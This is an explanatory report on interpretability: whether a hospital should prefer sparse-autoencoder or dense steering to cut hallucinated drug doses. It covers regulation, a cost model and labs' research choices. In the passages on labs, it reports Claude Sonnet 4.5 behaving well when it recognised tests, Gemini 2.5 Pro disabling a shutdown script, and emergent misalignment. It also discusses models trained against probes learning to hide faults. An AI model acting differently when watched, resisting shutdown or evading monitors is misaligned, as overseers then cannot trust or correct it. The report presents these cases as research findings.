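The EU's AI Act does not require high-risk systems to have inspectable internals. Article 13 requires them to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its capacities and limits and detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", the phrase Basu and colleagues quote. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, with the relevant figures in the instructions for use.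 None of these articles mentions activations or features. A hospital could plausibly comply while using a dense vector, if it documented the system's error rates and known failures and gave staff a way to monitor it. The documentation could include a named feature, but the hospital would still need the error rates, the known failures and the monitoring.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed these duties, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, which include triage of emergency patients, and from August 2028 to other high-risk systems. A dose assistant may belong to the second group, because the Act as adopted in 2024 also treats AI in many medical devices as high-risk. The obligations on risk management, data governance and human oversight for the listed uses did not change. The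 legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. According to Basu and colleagues, the agency emphasises transparency over the product's whole life and expects clinicians to be able to identify a model's errors. FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 comes closer to requiring explanations, because it exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. For a drug dose, that basis would be something like a page from a prescribing guide. A clinician cannot judge from the label of a steered feature whether 40 milligrams is the right dose.

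England's National Health Service already requires health software to have a hazard log, a clinical safety case and monitoring after launch, but its standards do not define interpretability for AI, according to Gigiu (2025) in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*. Gigiu proposes adding evidence from explanation methods at five stages, from identifying hazards to checking whether the explanations change after launch. The proposal is conceptual and uses a simulated sepsis-warning system as its example, so it doesn't show that adopting it would reduce accidents in hospitals.

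Explanations may also affect who pays after an accident. In *Explainability matters*, Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025) compare a system that gives only answers with one that explains them, and argue that explanations help divide responsibility between clinicians, hospitals and manufacturers. They think this could also reduce defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests or avoid treatments mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Error counts don't measure this benefit. But the benefit depends on explanations that clinicians can understand, and a feature label in an examiner's file doesn't give them one.

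Basu and colleagues want regulators to demand evidence that interpretability tools help people detect and correct errors. Under such a rule, the hospital would have to show that examiners who can read feature labels catch more bad edits than examiners who can't.

### When the sparse method is worth its extra errors

The hospital can compare the two methods by their expected costs. Let *N* be the number of answers the system will give, *h* the hallucination rate and *c* the average cost of one wrong answer. Let *q* be the chance that the steering has a serious side effect that nobody detects before launch, and *S* the cost of that side effect. The expected cost of a method is then

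cost = N·h·c + q·S

With the subscript s for sparse and d for dense, the sparse method costs less if

N·h_s·c + q_s·S < N·h_d·c + q_d·S

which rearranges to

(q_d − q_s)·S > N·(h_s − h_d)·c

The left side is the expected saving from avoided side effects, and the right side is the cost of the extra wrong answers.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system gives 100,000 answers a year and hallucinates in 8% of them under sparse steering and 6% under dense steering. Sparse steering then gives 2,000 more wrong answers a year. If it also lowers the chance of an undetected serious side effect by 0.05, it is worth choosing only if 0.05*S* exceeds 2,000*c*, where *S* is the harm from that side effect and *c* is the harm from one wrong answer. *S* must therefore be more than 40,000 times *c*.

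If pharmacists catch almost every wrong answer and each one wastes €10 of their time, the sparse method is better than the dense one only if *S* exceeds €400,000, and a single badly injured patient could cost more than that. If nobody checks the answers and the average wrong one costs €1,000, *S* has to exceed €40 million. For a side effect that would cost €5 million, the sparse method is better only when *c* is below €125.

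The table changes one number in the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Extra wrong answers | *S* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 40,000c |
| 5,000 answers instead of 100,000 | 100 | 2,000c |
| A gap of 10 points in hallucination rate instead of 2 | 10,000 | 200,000c |
| A difference in *q* of 0.01 instead of 0.05 | 2,000 | 200,000c |
| No difference in *q* | 2,000 | No value is high enough |

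Nobody has measured *q* for either method, and the evidence on predicting side effects gives little reason to assume a difference as large as 0.05. If a misleading label made examiners less careful, *q* could be higher for the sparse method, which would then be worse on both *q* and hallucination reduction.

The hallucination rates also need a consistent unit, because a hospital can't meaningfully compare one method's rate per sentence with another's rate per answer. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a study that found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences of medical text written by language models. If errors were independent, about 14% of ten-sentence answers would contain at least one.

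### What kind of side effect could justify the exchange

The formula treats *S* as a fixed cost, but most side effects do more damage the longer the system runs. Suppose a side effect makes an extra share *r* of all answers wrong, each at the usual cost *c*, and nobody notices for the whole year. Then S = N·r·c, and the condition becomes

(q_d − q_s)·r > h_s − h_d

With the example's numbers, *r* has to exceed 0.4. A side effect that spoilt 40% of answers would be hard to miss, so the risk of ordinary errors alone can't justify the sparse method here. The side effect would have to cause much worse errors than the invented doses that steering is meant to prevent. If each of its errors did 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, *r* would have to exceed only 0.4%, or 400 answers a year. A tendency to recommend fatal doses for children might be harmful enough, but a slight loss of arithmetic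 ability probably wouldn't be.

Good testing reduces the value of inspection. If tests catch four out of five serious side effects under either method, both values of *q* fall by 80%, and the difference between them falls from 0.05 to 0.01. *S* then has to exceed 200,000c. Monitoring after launch has a similar effect, because the hospital can switch the steering off before most of the damage is done. So inspection is most valuable for finding problems that testing and monitoring would miss or find too late.

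The hospital can also leave the model unsteered, which avoids the side effects of steering. Suppose the unsteered model hallucinates at a rate of 10%, and *q* is 0.01 for the sparse method and 0.06 for the dense one. The expected costs, in multiples of *c*, are as follows.

| Cost of a serious side effect | No steering | Sparse | Dense | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000c | 10,000 | 8,100 | 6,600 | Dense |
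| 40,000c | 10,000 | 8,400 | 8,400 | Sparse and dense tie |
| 100,000c | 10,000 | 9,000 | 12,000 | Sparse |
| 300,000c | 10,000 | 11,000 | 24,000 | No steering |

The sparse method is the best choice only when *S* is between 40,000c and 200,000c. Below that range, the dense method's greater accuracy outweighs the sparse method's auditability, and above it the hospital shouldn't steer at all. If the two values of *q* were 0.05 and 0.10, their difference would be the same, but the sparse method would never be the best choice. So even a large advantage in auditability isn't enough unless the sparse method's own risk is also low compared with the benefit of steering.

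A hospital might instead limit the chance of a serious side effect, regardless of how many ordinary errors a method prevents. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators set lower probability limits for more severe outcomes. The sparse method in the table would meet a 2% limit, but the dense method would not. This may be the strongest argument for accepting a less accurate method, but the hospital would need convincing evidence that the sparse method's risk is below 2%, which feature labels alone can't provide.

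Finally, *h* leaves out abstentions. If the dense method hallucinates less partly because it abstains more, the hospital should add a cost for each abstention. Suppose the dense method abstains on 5% more of the questions than the sparse one, and an abstention costs a tenth as much as a wrong answer. The sparse method's disadvantage then falls from 2,000c to 1,500c, and *S* has to exceed only 30,000c.

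### Methods other than steering

Both forms of steering may be the wrong tool. Prompting beat both by a wide margin on AxBench, though that benchmark doesn't measure hallucination. Basu and colleagues suggest training the model to act on the hazards it already detects, since training changes how the model generates text throughout. They also suggest using a linear probe to flag likely errors for human review. The probe doesn't change the answers, so it can't cause the side effects of steering, but it adds work for staff and may make them less alert to errors it doesn't flag. A hospital would have to build or test the probe on its own kind of text, because *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* reports that detectors made for general text failed on clinical hallucinations.

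Huang points out that retrieval, which finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, can supply facts that the model never learned. No steering method can do this. If the model has no record of a new drug, steering can at best make it abstain, while retrieval can find the dose. Retrieval can also be audited in a more useful way, because a clinician can compare the answer with the source. Systems can choose specific passages before they write each sentence, so that readers can trace the sentence to its evidence.

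The improvement depends heavily on what the system retrieves. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could lead to serious harm if a doctor acted on them. The team also sampled each model's answers repeatedly and counted the dangerous errors it gave with high consistency, labelled "confident dangerous errors" in the table.

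| Information given to the model | Right answers | High-risk errors | Confident dangerous errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Passages from one search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| Evidence written by clinicians | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |

The last row is an upper bound, since the clinicians knew the right answers when they wrote the evidence. Real searches achieved much less. But a hospital's own list of approved doses may be closer to the clinicians' evidence than to a general search, because it is short, current and written for the same purpose.

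These results also show the danger of using a single *c* for all wrong answers. The multi-step search gave more right answers than the single search but also more high-risk errors. If a high-risk error were 100 times as harmful as any other, the single search would do about 6% less total harm, despite being less accurate. The same could be true of two steering methods, so the hospital should weight each wrong answer by its likely harm before it compares them.

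On average, the models in this study gave high-risk wrong answers almost as consistently as right ones when asked the same question repeatedly. With no added information, their consistency scores were 88% for high-risk errors and 95% for right answers. Abstaining when repeated answers disagree reduced errors on short factual questions, but it would miss many of the errors that matter most here.

A safety case can combine these measures. The hospital could retrieve doses from its approved list, tell the model to abstain when the list has no entry, steer it to make abstention more reliable, and have a pharmacist check high-risk drugs. Combining them also changes the comparison between sparse and dense steering. If retrieval halves the gap in the worked example from 2 points to 1, the sparse method gives 1,000 extra wrong answers instead of 2,000, and *S* only has to exceed 20,000c. As steering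 matters less, it becomes easier to justify a weaker but inspectable edit, and also easier to justify not steering at all.

The hospital can't multiply the failure rates of its safeguards, because they may fail on the same questions. Wind and colleagues combined models in groups of three and took the majority answer. With no added information, all three chose the same wrong option on about 6% of questions, and the majority was on average no more accurate than the best single model in the group. High-risk errors were also concentrated in a few questions, with between 53% and 97% of the 34 models making one on each of the 15 worst. A pharmacist may also miss an invented dose because it looks plausible. The hospital therefore has to test the whole system with the steering on and off, and count the dangerous answers that still reach a patient in each case.

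## Why interpretability teams made different bets after 2024

A hospital has to judge a steering method by how well it works now, but a research team can also back a method that works poorly now if it expects to learn things from it that simpler methods can't reveal. Much of the disagreement over SAEs since 2024 is about how to weigh current performance against expected understanding. Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to judge SAEs mainly by their performance on practical tasks and made research on them a lower priority. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI kept using SAEs and related methods to investigate models. Goodfire, which had offered feature steering to outside developers, turned to training models with signals read from their activations.

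### Detecting harmful requests on unfamiliar prompts

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reported how well SAEs could help detect harmful intent from users, even in wording unlike anything the detector had seen. They chose this task because they expected SAEs to have an advantage. A classifier that can use only a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

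They compared two kinds of probe on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A dense probe gives a weight to every number in the activation *h*. A sparse probe gives weights only to the values of *k* chosen SAE features, the set *S*:

dense score = w · h + b

sparse score = Σ_{i∈S} wᵢ fᵢ(h) + b

The 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless instructions from another. To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and turned others into harmless tasks, such as counting the words in the request. The 3,850 unfamiliar prompts came from other collections and used different jailbreaks and harmless tasks.

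The dense probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Sparse probes with about 20 features nearly matched the dense probe on familiar prompts but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

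The team also trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. It scored only 0.002 lower than a probe trained on the original activations for familiar kinds of prompt, but 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones. The SAE had therefore discarded information that the probe needed mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

The SAE did help the team find a flaw in their data. One of the features that best separated the two training collections seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed such differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the dense probe too, since it might otherwise have learned the same shortcuts and done worse on unfamiliar prompts.

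Smith and colleagues decided to stop prioritising fundamental SAE research for the time being but to keep SAEs as a tool. They suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs, though they did not call them useless. The probing results alone would not have changed their plans. They also cited disappointing results on steering, including AxBench, and on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget something, as well as known flaws such as feature absorption.

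### The wider probing study

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also influenced the decision. It tested whether SAEs had an advantage in conditions where ordinary probes should struggle, such as few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. The 113 datasets covered a wide range of tasks, including judging whether a headline came from a newspaper's front page.

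For each dataset, they first used validation data to choose the best ordinary probe. They then added SAE probes to the candidates and chose again. If SAEs added something useful to a researcher's tools, the second choice should have done better on the test data. SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes on some datasets, but adding them gave no consistent improvement in any of the four conditions.

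Some of the early advantages of SAEs shrank when the team compared them with stronger baselines. When the SAE probes could use feature values from a whole text, their win rate against ordinary probes that read only the last token rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% against a dense probe that could also read the whole text. SAE features also revealed mislabelled examples in a grammar dataset, but ordinary probes could find them too, with more work.

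The two studies support each other less than two unrelated ones would, because they share two authors and both rely mainly on the Gemma Scope SAEs. Both also test detection rather than steering.

### What the probing tests show about SAEs

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that sparse probing is a poor test of SAEs in particular. Even if an SAE split every activation into meaningful features and missed nothing, he would not expect a probe limited to a few of those features to generalise much better than a dense one. The experiments test the hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which could be false even with a perfect SAE.

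Marks also argued that some of the negative results should lower expectations of interpretability as a whole, not just of SAEs. If a simple classifier solves a task, nobody needs to understand the model to solve it.

A member of the DeepMind team replied that the decision rested on all the evidence, and that colleagues disagreed about how much weight to give the harmful-intent experiment. But if practical usefulness is meant to justify SAEs, detecting harmful intent is a fair test. A sparse probe that came close to the dense one would have been good enough, but a large gap suggested that the SAE had not found the right concepts. In their report, Smith and colleagues partly concede Marks's point, since they are no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a dense probe on unfamiliar prompts.

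Marks's objection doesn't apply to the reconstruction test. The probe in that test could use everything in the SAE's output and still did worse, so the SAE was missing something.

Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in problems where nobody can collect the right examples. Suppose a classifier has to tell nurses from professors by their biographies, but every nurse in the data is a woman and every professor is a man. The examples can't show whether the classifier should use occupation or gender, but someone who can read feature labels can switch off the features for gender. Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words also works well on this task, which makes the demonstration less impressive. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would arise often if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

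On this view, SAEs are unlikely to have an advantage on invented drug doses, because the hospital can check doses against its approved list and collect as many right and wrong answers as a dense method needs. SAEs might help more with a problem that Marks mentions, distinguishing a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what it thinks the user believes. If clinicians' expectations are nearly always correct, ordinary examples won't separate the two.

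### Proxy tasks and simple methods

In December 2025, the DeepMind team announced a broader change of strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks as completely as possible. They now start from a concrete safety goal and measure progress towards it with a proxy task, a measurable problem on today's models. They try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, probing and dense steering, and develop something more complicated only if these fail.

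The DeepMind team's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic. The model showed no misalignment in the company's existing tests because it had become good at recognising tests and behaving well during them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a dense vector for awareness of being tested, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. According to the DeepMind team, the best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better despite years of work.

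If the vector contained something related to misbehaviour as well as test awareness, subtracting it could have caused the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal. The DeepMind team doubt this happened but say researchers have to check for it.

The team didn't always need to look inside the model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. Its written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

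The team now think they made a tactical error in 2024 by judging SAEs mainly on reconstruction and sparsity. Nobody knew how small the reconstruction error had to be before an SAE became useful, so they learned little from a better score. They still consider SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, and count the features for known and unknown entities among the successes. They value the study that found those features more as evidence that SAEs are useful for discovery than for what it showed about hallucination. They are also still interested in SAE research that is tested on a practical task, such as finding evidence that a model is scheming.

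### The case for longer-term work

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, defended the more ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares testing a model's behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each test gives a little information, and the tester can stay misled for a long time, whereas a proper debugger can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail on a new kind of model.

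Gao's evidence of progress comes from models that OpenAI trained to have few internal connections. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour of an ordinary model. In the sparsely connected models, about half a dozen channels and neurons explain behaviours of similar complexity. But OpenAI had to train these models from scratch, so the result doesn't show that anyone can explain an existing model as simply. Gao also says every current method scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding researchers have devised.

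One reply to Gao was that full understanding may be impossible, because a model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind, and an answer to even a narrow question could be wrong because of some structure that nobody examined. If the goal is only somewhat more reliable answers, Gao's approach is hard to distinguish from the pragmatic one. Another reply supported Gao, arguing that pragmatic methods may work only up to a point, because the more developers optimise against an internal signal, the more they select for models that hide what it measures.

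The DeepMind team disagree among themselves about how much curiosity-driven research to do. They accept that it may produce the biggest breakthroughs, but think it already attracts more researchers than its value justifies. So they differ from curiosity-driven researchers mostly over what the next researcher should work on, and each side wants the other's work to continue.

Gao's argument gives a research funder a reason to support methods that perform poorly today, but it doesn't help a hospital choose between two edits this year. Better understanding in 2030 won't prevent the hallucinated doses that a weaker edit allows now.

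### Diagnosis at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic committed early to long-term research. *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) describes the company's interpretability work as laying a foundation, with the immediate aim of dealing with superposition, the packing of many concepts into fewer dimensions. Anthropic's researchers relied mainly on SAEs for this in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 they used cross-layer transcoders to trace Claude's default refusal, and SAEs were among the tools in their exercise on finding a hidden objective. Marks, who worked on that exercise, later noted that searching the training data by meaning was also a good way to find the objective.

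Anthropic has not tied this work to one method. It used a dense vector in the Sonnet 4.5 audit, and in 2026 its researchers found that plain-language descriptions of activations helped an auditing agent more than SAE features did. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discusses using interpretability as a test set, an independent check on a model after training. A feature used for that check doesn't have to be good for steering a model in use.

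OpenAI has used SAEs in a similar way to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. Its researchers compared GPT-4o's SAE features before and after the harmful training, looked for those that changed most, and found one they called a "misaligned persona". OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* looked instead at features that had become less active. Several of these represented a helpful assistant, and experiments linked them causally to good behaviour. The SAE had about 2 million features.

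*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, December 2025) extended this work with attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular reply. The features in these studies have causal effects, so OpenAI could in principle steer with them. The SAE helped to explain the misalignment, but the team also found that ordinary training on a few hundred harmless examples restored the model's good behaviour without steering.

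### Goodfire's move from steering to training

Goodfire came closest to selling the kind of intervention the hospital is considering. In September 2024, it released *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* along with a chat interface in which users could turn labelled features up and down. The developers noticed that some features steered the model reliably, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. According to a notice added in February 2026, Goodfire has deprecated the chat interface and its API. The notice gives no reason.

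That month, Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* set out a new programme of using interpretability to see what a model would learn from each training example and to choose which parts it keeps. SAEs still have a role. In one illustration, a model learns from mathematics solutions written in pirate slang, and SAE features separate the mathematics part of the update from the pirate part. Removing the pirate directions from the update doesn't work, because the model learns the slang another way. Goodfire says it has other algorithms that do work.

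The company's first detailed result concerns hallucination. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B to correct its own false statements in long answers about subjects such as law, biology and history. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search to label claims and corrections, then trained four probes to predict those labels from Gemma's activations.

1. One probe finds the checkable claims in an answer.
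2. A second probe estimates whether each claim is false.
3. When a claim looks false, the system asks the model whether to keep, retract or correct it, and the model writes a response.
4. The other two probes score retractions and corrections, and the score becomes part of the reward for training.

The full reward also depends on whether the response is readable and on topic:

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

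Scoring the first 300 training steps with the probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 if Gemini had checked every response. The trained system can also write 32 responses to each suspect claim and use the probes to choose one.

| System | Reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Trained model without the probes | 10% |
| Trained model, corrections kept separate from the answer | 31% |
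| Original model with the probes, corrections inserted into the answer | About the same as the row above |
| Trained model, corrections inserted, best of 32 responses | 58% |

The 58% reduction is for the whole system, and training directly accounts for only 10 points of it. The largest part, 35 points, comes from inserting corrections while the model is still writing, which makes its later claims more accurate. The last 13 points come from the corrections and retractions themselves. Adding the probes and inserted corrections to the original model, without any training, achieves about half of the total reduction.

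The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer on its own, compared with 63.6 for the original, and about 59 when the system inserted corrections, so the result did not come mainly from saying less. But many of the successful interventions were retractions, which mark a claim as doubtful without correcting it. The system caught 56% of the hallucinations that the trained model still produced. Of those it caught, it corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and failed to resolve 42%, so overall it missed or failed to resolve about two thirds of the trained model's hallucinations.

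Side effects on standard tests were small. In its summary of the work, *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire reports no degradation, although accuracy on MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. Scores on the other nine benchmarks changed by a point or less. A more serious limitation is that Gemini both supplied the training labels and graded the results, so a type of error that Gemini misses would go undetected in both. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

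The "features" in the title come from probes, which are classifiers trained on labelled examples, and not from SAEs. The result is therefore not evidence for using named sparse features to control hallucination. The system also changes the model's weights and the text of its answers rather than steering it. A clinician could read and check each correction, which is a practical kind of auditability that clamping a feature doesn't provide. But nobody has a list of what the training changed inside the model, and Prasad and colleagues say that the mechanisms are still unclear. They did not compare their system with either kind of steering.

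By May 2026, Goodfire's researchers were also questioning whether single directions are the right units for understanding a model. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* argues that many concepts lie along curved surfaces in activation space, and that each SAE feature covers only part of one. For temperature, one feature responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat. The researchers group related features to recover the whole shape, and still consider SAEs useful if people remember this limitation. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, by Fel, Kowal and Byun, replaces single directions with small groups of them, and finds that most concepts in the vision models it studied need more than one dimension.

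If the model also represents doubt about facts along a curve, feature 4,112 might represent only one degree of doubt, and clamping it to a high value could push the activation off the curve. A mean-difference vector would have the same problem, since it also pushes in a straight line. Goodfire (2026) reports that steering along the curve changes behaviour more cleanly than ordinary steering vectors. If this holds for hallucination, steering along the curve may be better than both of the hospital's options.

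### Where the teams disagree about hallucination

None of these teams, in the work described here, recommends clamping a labelled feature in a deployed model to reduce hallucination. DeepMind and Anthropic have used sparse features to find out how models recognise what information they have. OpenAI's main proposal on hallucination, by Kalai and colleagues, is to change how tests score answers so that guessing is rewarded less. A developer could combine this with Goodfire's approach by rewarding abstention appropriately and using probes to make fact-checking cheaper during training. The arguments over SAEs are mostly about how to do research, and a hospital can't use them to tell which edit would leave fewer invented doses.

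Researchers disagree over whether developers should train on a model's internal signals at all. Critics of Goodfire's programme argue that a model trained this way may learn to hide a fault from the probes instead of correcting it, and that developers could then no longer use the probes to inspect it. Goodfire's main defence is that the reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training can raise its reward only by changing what it writes, not by changing its own activations. After training, the reward probes worked equally well for identifying good corrections from the trained model's activations and from the original's.

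This result is encouraging, but it covers 360 training steps on one fairly small model, and Prasad and colleagues say further training might change it. Goodfire also suggests using some interpretability tools for training and reserving others for testing. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast with two of the company's leaders, the host says these techniques are still immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet.

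Training a model against probes is less risky when the target is invented facts than when it is hidden objectives. If a model learned to write false doses that the probes didn't detect, a hospital could still find the errors by comparing the model's answers with a list of approved doses. A developer who trains away signs of deception may have nothing similar to check the model against.
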